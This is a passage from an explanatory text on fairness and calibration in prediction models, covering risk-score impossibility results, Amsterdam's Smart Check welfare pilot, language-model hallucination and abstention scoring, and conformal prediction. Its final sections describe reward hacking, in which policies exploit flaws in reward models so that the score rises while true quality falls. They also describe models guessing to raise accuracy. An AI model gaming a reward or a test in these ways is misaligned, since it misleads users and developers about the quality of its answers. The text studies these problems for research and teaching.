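Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result that doesn't depend on a threshold. They consider scores that are probabilities and ask for three things:

- The score is calibrated within each group.
- Truly negative people have the same average score in both groups.
- Truly positive people have the same average score in both groups.

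They proved that a score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups have the same base rate.

The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Let x be the average score of truly negative people and y the average score of truly positive people, the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, so

(1 − p) × x + p × y = p

which rearranges to

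x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p)

The left side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must also be the same. The only exception is when x = 0 and y = 1, where the division is undefined and the model predicts every person's outcome correctly and with certainty.

For instance, suppose the base rates are 0.5 and 0.3, and negative people have an average score of 0.3 in both groups. Positive people must then average 0.7 in the first group but only 0.3 in the second, so the score does not separate positive from negative people in the second group.

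When groups have equal base rates, a risk score can meet all three fairness conditions and still be useless. Giving everyone the base rate as their score would meet them, but it wouldn't help a judge distinguish higher-risk defendants from lower-risk ones. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that even coming close to meeting all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. Their theorem applies to any method of assigning risk, including human judgement. They don't recommend one condition over another.

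A more accurate model can have a smaller gap between groups on one measure and a larger gap on another. Liu, Khalil and Goel (2026), in *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, compared several models on a small heart-disease dataset. The best had an accuracy of 0.99, and for one of the traits they examined, its error rates differed between groups by 0.03, compared with 0.20 for a logistic regression with an accuracy of 0.84. But the share of people it labelled positive differed by 0.35, compared with 0.23 for the regression. Across all their datasets, the most accurate models did not consistently have smaller fairness gaps.

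### A welfare model built to be fair

Broward's score came from a private company, and courts were already using it when the argument about its fairness began. Amsterdam tried to settle the question of fairness before putting a model into use. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to flag welfare applications that might contain serious errors or fraud.

The Dutch government used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the affair in 2021. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how city staff hoped to avoid a repeat by consulting outside experts, planning bias tests and choosing an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets people see how each input affects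 the score.

Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as stand-ins for them such as postcodes. A score above 0.56 sent the application to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The model did not reject anyone, but an investigation could delay payments. More than half of the investigations of applications found nothing wrong.

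The city also had to decide how to define fairness. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the first model's results by nationality under several definitions. The PPV and accuracy rows are calculated from its figures.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
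| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| PPV | 60.4% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy | 60% | 58% |

Accuracy was again almost the same for both groups. The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, but PPV suggests bias against Dutch applicants, because flags were more often wrong for them.

Amsterdam chose to equalise the second row, which Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share. The city reasoned that needless investigations harm people, so every group should bear the same share of them. It thought PPV gave too much weight to the model's efficiency.

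Wrongly flagging the same share of all applicants in each group can still produce unequal false positive rates. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants warranted investigation. If the model wrongly flagged 14% of all applicants in each group, it would flag 26% of the Dutch applicants who did not warrant investigation and 35% of the non-Dutch applicants who did not.

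### How the bias changed direction

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations and then ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western nationality, and men were 14% more likely than women.

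The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found roughly the reverse. Caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted its training examples. Among past cases that had warranted investigation, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. They did the opposite among cases that had not warranted investigation. This weakened the link in the training data between the characteristics of non-Western applicants and wrongdoing.

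It nearly eliminated the gap by nationality on the test data. But the difference in how often a flag was wrong grew, as Chouldechova's identity would suggest, and so did the gap between parents and other applicants. The city had not checked for bias against parents. Its entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register, *Researchworthiness*, reported that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics and judged applications better than staff did.

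The city then used the model on nearly 1,600 live applications in the spring and summer of 2023. This pilot reversed the pattern of the first test. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants.

Lighthouse Reports found that the model increased the number of investigations and was barely better than the old process at finding cases that warranted one. But openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and calls the bias analysis inconclusive.

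Distribution shift probably explains the extra flags. More than half of the training cases had warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only around 7% of the beneficiary population. A model trained on so many suspicious cases tends to score ordinary applicants too high. The city could have raised the threshold, but the differences between groups might have remained.

The reversal is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women and that the model wrongly flagged 88 women and 72 men, or 22% more women than men. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five. With numbers like these, the city could not tell whether the model was seriously biased.

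Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The pilot's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted to continue testing for about another year. In April 2024 the city council backed Groot Wassink's decision. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for a review by the consultants Deloitte.

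### Choosing a measure by the harm

Amsterdam asked who would suffer from each kind of error and chose a measure accordingly. The answer depends on what a flag leads to. People who are wrongly flagged have the most to lose when a flag leads to jail or a home visit, but when it brings extra help, as some risk scores for people on probation are meant to do, the harm falls on those the model misses.

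Judges or investigators who act directly on a risk score have good reason to want it calibrated across groups. If a score of 7 means a higher risk for one group than for another, they have an incentive to also consider a person's group, which a fair score is supposed to make unnecessary.

*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) used the Broward data to show that the trade-off between public safety and common fairness constraints can be large. Chouldechova notes that published estimates put the harm of missing a reoffender at 2.6 to 15 times that of a false alarm. Those estimates are value judgements, and a defendant jailed without cause would probably weigh the two errors differently.

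Picking one measure and one pair of groups can also make matters worse for other groups. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, warned that reweighting by nationality might leave bias against groups such as migrant women, and that the city would struggle to detect it.

### When the labels are biased

All of these measures compare a prediction with a recorded outcome, and the record may be wrong. COMPAS is meant to predict reoffending, but the data contain only arrests. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. Many people who reoffended must therefore have no new arrest on record.

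Using arrests to measure reoffending distorts the fairness comparison if police catch reoffenders in one group more often. Suppose 40% of each of two groups reoffend, but police arrest three quarters of the reoffenders in one and half in the other. The recorded base rates are then 30% and 20%. A score perfectly calibrated to arrests will rate the first group as riskier, and an audit against arrest records won't detect the problem. But the true base rates are equal, so the impossibility theorem would not require a trade-off if the score were judged against actual reoffending.

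Nobody can tell from arrest records alone how much this applies to Broward County. Better labels would require other evidence, which may not exist for undetected crimes.

Smart Check had a similar weakness. Its labels came from past investigations, and the city admitted that the labels were open to interpretation. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam warned that a model trained on such records would inherit historical biases. But the first model can't simply have copied the bias the city measured in its caseworkers, because the two biases ran in opposite directions.

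In health care, researchers have been able to check a biased label against a better one. American health systems used an algorithm that predicted patients' costs to choose who would get extra care. Obermeyer and colleagues found that its scores were roughly calibrated for costs across racial groups. But Black patients had lower costs than equally ill white patients, so the scores understated Black patients' need for care, and an audit of costs alone would have missed this.

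### Searching for the groups nobody listed

Even with good labels, an audit usually checks only groups defined in advance. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to search for other groups by sorting people into "pockets", sets of people whose characteristics predict the outcome in similar ways.

The researchers form the pockets using a random forest, a collection of decision trees trained to predict the outcome. Two people count as similar if many of the trees sort them into the same final branch. The researchers form a second set of pockets with a simpler linear model, to catch errors that follow one strong predictor. They then compare the audited model's average prediction in each pocket with the actual outcomes, using only people who were not used to form the pockets. They also check whether the error differs between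 groups, such as Black and white patients, within the same pocket.

This separates two problems that look the same in group averages. A model may underestimate illness for everyone who is very sick, which hurts Black patients more if a larger share of them are very sick. Or it may underestimate illness for Black patients compared with similar white patients. Correcting the scores of very sick people would address the first problem but could leave the second.

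One test used synthetic data modelled on the care algorithm and converted the algorithm's score into a prediction of illness. The average error was too small to detect, but the score underestimated illness in a subgroup containing a third of the records and overestimated it elsewhere. Black patients were over-represented in that subgroup, and a racial gap remained within it.

The researchers also audited APACHE IVa, which predicts deaths in intensive care. In a low-risk subgroup that made up half of the stays they examined, it predicted more than twice as many deaths as occurred.

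When Modenesi and colleagues planted errors affecting one group in 17 simulated datasets, their method located the errors better than the best alternative in 15, with a false alarm rate near or below 5%. It did worse than a rival method when errors depended on a characteristic unrelated to the outcome. It normally requires at least 100 people in each group it compares within a pocket, so a pilot the size of Amsterdam's could support only a few such comparisons. The method also relies on recorded outcomes, so an audit of COMPAS would still measure calibration to arrests.

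### Leaving the decision to people

Some critics think that cities should not build these systems at all. Amnesty International (2023) argues that experience shows that it is almost impossible to develop algorithms free of bias or discrimination. Amsterdam's Participation Council, an advisory body that included welfare recipients, called for an end to Smart Check in March 2022, more than a year before the pilot. It considered the use of personal data disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. De Zwart goes further and objects to judging people by data about past behaviour, a practice that better testing would not change.

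The case for automation rests partly on the flaws of human judgement. Chouldechova points to a large body of research in which statistical risk tools were more accurate than professionals. When Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, it went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, who worked on the model, told the reporters that returning to the old process was also a decision. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold algorithms to a higher standard than human staff.

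Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the Participation Council, said the council had always called the existing caseworker system discriminatory. She and other advocates wanted the city to focus on the rising cost of living and the burden of paperwork. De Zwart suggested an algorithm that looks for people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. A false positive from that model might lead to an unnecessary letter instead of a visit from an investigator.

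## Language models that answer when they do not know

COMPAS gave judges a score from 1 to 10, which they could read as a degree of risk. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes fluent text that often reads the same whether the answer is well supported or a guess. Researchers call a plausible but false statement from such a model a hallucination.

Test accuracy counts a hallucination as one wrong answer, and usually counts "I don't know" the same way. But users can look elsewhere if they get no answer, whereas they may act on a convincing false one.

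### Measuring overconfidence

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and attaches a confidence to each answer.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 540 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.90 | 400 | 280 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The model is right 820 times, so its accuracy is 0.82. To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), an evaluator groups the answers by stated confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps according to group size:

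0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.03 + 0.08 = 0.11

In the second group, someone who took the 0.90 at face value would expect 40 wrong answers and get 120.

A low ECE does not guarantee that the confidence figures are useful. If a model got 82% of its answers right and gave every answer a confidence of 0.82, its ECE would be zero, but nobody could use the figures to pick out the doubtful answers. Overconfidence and underconfidence can also cancel out within a group of answers, so a low ECE can hide poor calibration for one part of the population.

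Guo, Pleiss and colleagues drew attention to overconfidence in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). They found that large image classifiers of the time were more accurate than a small network from the 1990s but far more overconfident. Their remedy was temperature scaling. A classifier computes a raw score z for each possible answer before it converts the scores into probabilities, and temperature scaling divides every raw score by the same number T:

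probability of answer i = exp(zᵢ/T) / (sum of exp(zⱼ/T) over all answers)

With raw scores of 4, 1 and 0, the first answer has a probability of 0.94 when the temperature T is 1 and 0.74 when T is 2. The order of the answers stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Developers choose T by fitting it to labelled cases kept out of training.

A single temperature T can't correct every kind of overconfidence. If each question in the example had two possible answers, the best-fitting T would be about 1.7. It would lower confidences of 0.95 to 0.85 and 0.90 to 0.78, reducing the ECE from 0.11 to about 0.06. The first group would then be underconfident, while the second would still be overconfident.

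Temperature scaling also depends on the data used to fit it. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) tested classifiers on increasingly distorted images and other shifted data. Calibration generally got worse as the shift grew, even in models that temperature scaling had calibrated well on the original data. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks gave better calibration under shift.

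Language models can start out well calibrated and become less so with further training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints two charts of GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions. The model's confidence closely matched its share of right answers after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, but the match was much worse after reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher scores for its responses.

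### Why true training data still produce false answers

Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. False statements in the training data can cause such errors, but the researchers prove that pretraining would produce some even if every training sentence were true.

Their proof compares writing a true statement with the easier task of recognising one. Imagine a test in which half of the statements are valid and half are random errors. Any language model can take this test if an evaluator counts a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. The theorem then says

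share of errors in generated text ≥ 2 × error rate on the recognition test − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid responses, E is the number of possible errors, and δ measures one kind of miscalibration.

If a birthday never appeared in the training data, a model with no information about it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the evaluator counts every date as invalid. It is right about the random errors but wrong about the true dates, which are half the test cases, so its error rate is 0.5. There are two valid responses, the true date and "I don't know", and 364 errors, while δ is zero. The model must be wrong at least 2 × 0.5 − 2/364, or about 99.5%, of the time. By direct count, it is wrong for 364 dates out of 365.

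This model's probabilities are reasonable, since each date has a chance of about 1 in 365, but when it has to write one date, that date will probably be wrong. A model could avoid this error by always writing "I don't know", but it would then predict ordinary text poorly, which pretraining penalizes.

The number of facts that appear only once in the training data gives a rough estimate of how many others are missing. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a pretrained model will hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

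The theorem applies to pretrained models, so it doesn't make hallucination unavoidable in finished products. A program with a list of stored answers and a calculator could answer the questions it covers and respond "I don't know" to everything else. Developers train models further to reduce hallucinations, and the researchers offer a second argument for why this hasn't eliminated them.

### How accuracy rewards guessing

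If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing can raise the score but never lower it. A model asked for a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point if it picks a random date, and no chance if it says "I don't know". Over thousands of questions, a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits when it is unsure.

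Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from popular rankings in mid-2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses another model to score responses from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that an honest "I don't know" may score lower than a helpful answer with factual errors.

They propose to state a confidence target t in each question and charge t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Abstaining scores zero. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

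p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. For a target of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.80 − 0.20 × 3 = 0.20, so the model should give it. At 70%, the expected score is 0.70 − 0.30 × 3 = −0.20, and it should abstain. (The 2025 preprint prints a penalty of 2 for this target, but the later journal version uses 3.)

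Exams have long penalized wrong answers. India's engineering entrance exam does, and the American SAT once did. The new advice is to state the penalty in the question itself and to change the main benchmarks instead of adding separate hallucination tests, which developers can ignore if guessing still improves a model's place in the best-known rankings.

The researchers prove that scoring by accuracy rewards guessing, but they don't directly show how much of today's hallucination this causes. Showing that would require training similar models under different scoring rules and comparing them. Their explanation is still plausible, because developers use benchmark scores to choose between training methods and decide which models to release.

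### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI published to test models without web search. A grader marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The first two rows below come from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025). The other rows come from a rerun by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

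| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| Rerun: GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Rerun: o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| Rerun, told to guess: GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| Rerun, told to guess: o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

In OpenAI's figures, the older model, o4-mini, was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-thinking-mini but gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. When GPT-5-thinking-mini gave an answer, it was right about 46% of the time (22 out of 48), compared with 24% for o4-mini.

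The last two rows give the results when the question included a statement that only right answers earned credit and an instruction to guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini then overtook o4-mini in accuracy. It attempted about 62 more questions in every 100 and got about 6 more right, so roughly one in eleven of its extra guesses was correct. Most of its earlier abstentions had therefore been sensible.

With a penalty of one point for each wrong answer, GPT-5-thinking-mini would score −4 per 100 questions and o4-mini would score −51. Both would score lower than a program that answered "I don't know" to every question, which would score zero.

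### The same accuracy with fewer wrong answers

Suppose two models each have an accuracy of 0.82. Model C answers every question and gets 18% wrong. Model D gets 4% wrong and abstains on 14%.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 82% | 82% |
| Wrong | 18% | 4% |
| No answer | 0% | 14% |
| Share of given answers that are right | 82% | 95% |
| Score if an error costs 1 | 64 | 78 |
| Score if an error costs 3 | 28 | 70 |
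| Score if an error costs 9 | −80 | 46 |

Someone who acts on every answer will act on 18 wrong answers per 100 questions with model C and 4 with model D. But with D, a person or another system has to deal with the 14 unanswered questions.

A developer who cares only about accuracy would have a reason to make model D guess. If a tenth of the new guesses were right, accuracy would rise from 0.82 to 0.834, but the share of wrong answers would also rise, from 4% to 16.6%.

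### What the AA-Omniscience hallucination rate divides

Some benchmarks now count wrong answers separately. *AA-Omniscience*, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. A language model generated the questions from academic and industry sources (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025).

The benchmark reports accuracy and a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It also reports a "hallucination rate":

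wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The denominator leaves out every question the model got right, so the rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one, not how often its answers are wrong. Model C would have a hallucination rate of 18/18, or 100%, and model D a rate of 4/18, or 22%.

A model with a higher hallucination rate can still give fewer wrong answers. Suppose one model answers 90% of questions correctly and 8% wrongly, and doesn't answer the other 2%, while a second answers 50% correctly and 10% wrongly, and doesn't answer the other 40%. The hallucination rate counts wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly, so it is 8/10, or 80%, for the first model and 10/50, or 20%, for the second. Yet for every 100 questions, the first model gives 8 wrong answers out of 98 and the second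 gives 10 out of 60, so a user who reads an answer from the first is less likely to be misled.

The rate can vary widely between models. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Accuracy rose by four points. Guessing less would normally lower accuracy, because some guesses are right by luck, so the new model must also have learned more facts or made better use of those it had learned.

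In October, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so later results aren't comparable with September's. In early December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy on the revised test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at 79%, and the highest net score, at 67. These figures imply that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Since it failed to answer 21% correctly, its hallucination rate was roughly 12/21, or 57%.

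Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, had the third lowest, at 8%. A small model can do well on this measure by detecting that a question is beyond its ability and declining to answer. OpenAI gives the example of a question in Māori. A model that has learned no Māori can decline, while one that has learned a little has to estimate whether that is enough to answer correctly.

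Three settings of Claude Fable 5.2 had the top three net scores, and the lowest of these was 64, so Gemini 4 Carbon can't have answered much more than 65% of the questions correctly. Which kind of model is better depends on how much harm an error does. Suppose a model with a 4% hallucination rate is right on 60% of questions and so wrong on 1.6% (4% of the remaining 40%). Fable beats it by 67 to 58 if each wrong answer loses one point, but trails it by 43 to 55 if each loses three.

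Leaked questions don't seem to explain these results. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average.

The phrase "hallucination rate" also has no fixed meaning outside this benchmark. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2%, which the company changed later that day. A spokesperson said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points between runs and that the company had corrected its figures to give the best estimate. Variation of that size can't explain the difference between 4.2% and the 51% that Artificial Analysis found, so the two figures almost certainly measure different things.

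### What abstention costs

Developers can make a model abstain more often by having it check its own answers. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple version of this on four leading models in February 2026. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, then gave its first answer if it judged that the two agreed and abstained if not. The table's shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

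| | Right | Wrong | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who judged it by accuracy would reject it. But with the check, Gemini 3 Pro gave 10 fewer right answers and 19 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. The check is therefore worth using if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. For the other three models, that threshold is even lower.

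This method also requires running the model three times for each question, and the model will still give a false answer if it makes the same mistake twice. Copies of a medical classifier also share some errors, so their agreement doesn't prove that they are right.

The four models also abstained more as the stated penalty for an error rose, but they were too confident to abstain enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, even though the question included the amount of credit for an abstention.

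A common objection to abstention is that people want answers. InfoQ (2025) quotes a reader who noticed that GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on more than half of SimpleQA and wrote that "nobody would use something that did that". The objection is clearly right in the extreme case, since a model that always abstains is useless even though it never hallucinates.

But the 52% figure overstates the problem for ordinary use. SimpleQA contains obscure questions, such as the years in which a particular member of the López de Santa Anna family was vice president, and the models had to answer from memory. They would presumably abstain less on easier questions or with a search engine. The extra answers from o4-mini were also mostly false, so its users gained very little from them.

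How often a model should abstain depends on its use. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. They concede that real users rarely state a confidence target, so a model that follows stated penalties in a test may misjudge the stakes in a normal conversation. Their three categories also exclude hedged answers such as "probably 1846, but check". Language models used as graders sometimes mark a long wrong answer as correct, which rewards bluffing regardless of the official penalty for wrong answers.

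### Stating a confidence

A model can give a doubtful answer with a warning or a probability instead of withholding it. Users can then decide whether to rely on the answer based on how much error they can tolerate. This approach works only if the stated confidence is reasonably calibrated and users pay attention to it.

Models taking Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert questions, state their confidence in each answer. When Kalai and colleagues reviewed the benchmark, every reported accuracy was below 30%, and most models had a calibration error above 70%. Newer models have much higher accuracy on many tests, so these figures describe the models of that time.

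Calibration error doesn't measure hallucination either. A model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero, but its statements are still false, and some readers would overlook the low confidence scores. A model that is always right but always reports 0% confidence has the worst possible calibration error.

Exact probabilities can also sound odd in conversation. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that is "1/365 certain" of a birthday, and suggest testing behaviour instead. An evaluator sets several confidence targets, such as 50%, 75% and 90%, and checks whether the model answers when its chance of being right is above the target and abstains when it isn't.

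### Sets of answers with guaranteed coverage

When two labels are plausible, a classifier can return both. Conformal prediction builds sets of labels that contain the true label at a chosen rate, say 90%. The developer takes labelled cases that the model has not trained on and scores how poorly the true label fits each case, for instance as one minus the probability the model gave that label. The developer then sets a threshold that 90% of these scores fall at or below. For a new case, the set includes every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

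If the threshold is 0.7, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.3. An easy image might get one label, and a difficult image might get two or three. The method works with any classifier, even a badly calibrated one, because the threshold comes from the model's actual results.

The guarantee is an average over all cases from the same source, so it can fail for a small group. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima demonstrated this in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (November 2026). One of their tasks was to tell waterbirds from landbirds in a dataset where waterbirds usually appear over water. With a target of 90%, the sets from an ordinarily trained model contained the right label for 89% of all images but only 51% of waterbirds on land.

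These birds made up just 2.5% of the images. If the sets cover the other groups 90% of the time, the overall figure is

0.975 × 0.90 + 0.025 × 0.51 ≈ 0.89

so the failure costs one percentage point. The average hides it for the same reason that overall accuracy can hide a model's errors on a small group of patients.

To fix this, the researchers calculated a separate threshold for each group, defined by the kind of bird and the background. This raised coverage of the worst group from 51% to 85% without any retraining. Across their two datasets and four image networks, the choice of training method changed worst-group coverage by up to 36 percentage points when all groups shared one threshold, but by at most 2.4 points when each group had its own.

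Separate thresholds can make the sets larger. The average set grew with all four networks on the bird images but shrank with all four on the other dataset, where the task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of faces. In the waterbird example, the average set grew from 0.98 labels to 1.21 overall, and from 1.08 to 1.28 for the worst group. With only two possible labels, at least a fifth of all sets, and more than a quarter in the worst group, now contained both, which is no more helpful than "I don't know". Training aimed at the worst group tended to make that group's sets smaller again, though the evidence for this was weak.

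Equal coverage doesn't ensure equal outcomes. Octadion and colleagues cite an experiment by Cresswell and colleagues in which people made decisions using prediction sets. The rule that equalised coverage across groups produced the largest gap in their outcomes, because some groups got larger, less useful sets.

The method also needs to know which group a new case belongs to. Predicting the group from the image worked nearly as well as knowing it in 30 of 34 combinations of data, network and training method. But when the group is a personal trait, the software would be guessing sensitive information that people had not disclosed, and the researchers advise against this for decisions about individuals.

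They tested changes in the mix of groups and found that coverage within each group stayed stable. They did not test changes within a group, such as pictures from a new camera, where the guarantee no longer applies.

All of these experiments used images with two possible labels. A language model can return a set of options on a multiple-choice question, but an open question has no short list of possible answers, and people can word each answer in many ways. Researchers have adapted conformal prediction to decide when a language model should abstain, so the user gets one answer or none, and no list is needed.

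## Reward models used as a training target

Scoring a language model by accuracy rewards guessing, even if nobody intends it. The risk of rewarding unintended behavior is more direct when developers train a model to raise a score. Tasks such as giving advice or writing a story have no answer key, so the score often comes from a reward model, a second model trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer.

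### How developers train and test a reward model

Developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then train the reward model to give every answer a score, so that the difference between two scores predicts the choice:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 0.73. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The developers keep some pairs out of training, and the reward model's test accuracy is the share of these pairs in which the preferred answer scores higher. Random guessing would average 50%.

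A finished reward model is commonly used in one of two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the user gets the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself, called the policy, is adjusted so that its answers score higher. Both methods favor answers with high scores, and an answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model scores it too highly for its quality.

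### One overrated answer in a hundred

Suppose 1% of a language model's answers are bad but always get the top score because they exploit a flaw in the reward model. About 2% of random test pairs (1 − 0.99²) contain at least one such answer. If the reward model ranks all of those pairs incorrectly and 82% of the others correctly, its accuracy falls from 0.82 to about 0.80, which a test with 1,000 pairs could hardly detect.

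If each answer independently has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that the reward model scores above any sound answer, a set of 64 answers contains at least one flawed answer 1 − 0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 47% of the time. Best-of-64 sampling then picks a flawed answer from every such set.

Even a reward model with 98% accuracy can fail like this. In the next table, the reward model ranks all ordinary answers perfectly. Their true quality follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while the flawed answers have a quality of −2.

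| Answers sampled | Chance of picking a flawed one | Average true quality of the pick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | −0.02 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.91 |
| 16 | 15% | 1.21 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.28 |
| 256 | 92% | −1.63 |

With 256 samples, the user would be much better off with a random answer. The reward model's score rises all the way down the table, so the developer gets no warning. Reinforcement learning can make this worse because the policy may start writing kinds of answers that it almost never wrote before, and a test set collected earlier may contain none of them.

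### True quality that rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in real language models. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and scored the policies' answers with the gold model.

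Both scores rose at first. With more optimisation, the small model's score kept rising while the gold score fell. Researchers call this over-optimisation. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The researchers tracked how far each policy had moved from its starting point using KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two versions of a model give to the same answers. It is zero if the versions are identical, and for best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.2 for best-of-64. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score relative to the start follows these curves:

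best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α determines how quickly quality improves at first, and β determines how soon the reward model's errors outweigh the improvement. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.25, it peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 147 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

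Reward models reached higher peaks when they were larger or trained on more comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. There was also weak evidence that reward models with the same prediction error on held-out pairs withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size. Held-out tests may therefore help to rank reward models trained on similar labels, but a developer also needs to know when to stop optimising.

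One common safeguard is to subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the reward. In these experiments it worked no better than stopping early, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

### Length as a shortcut

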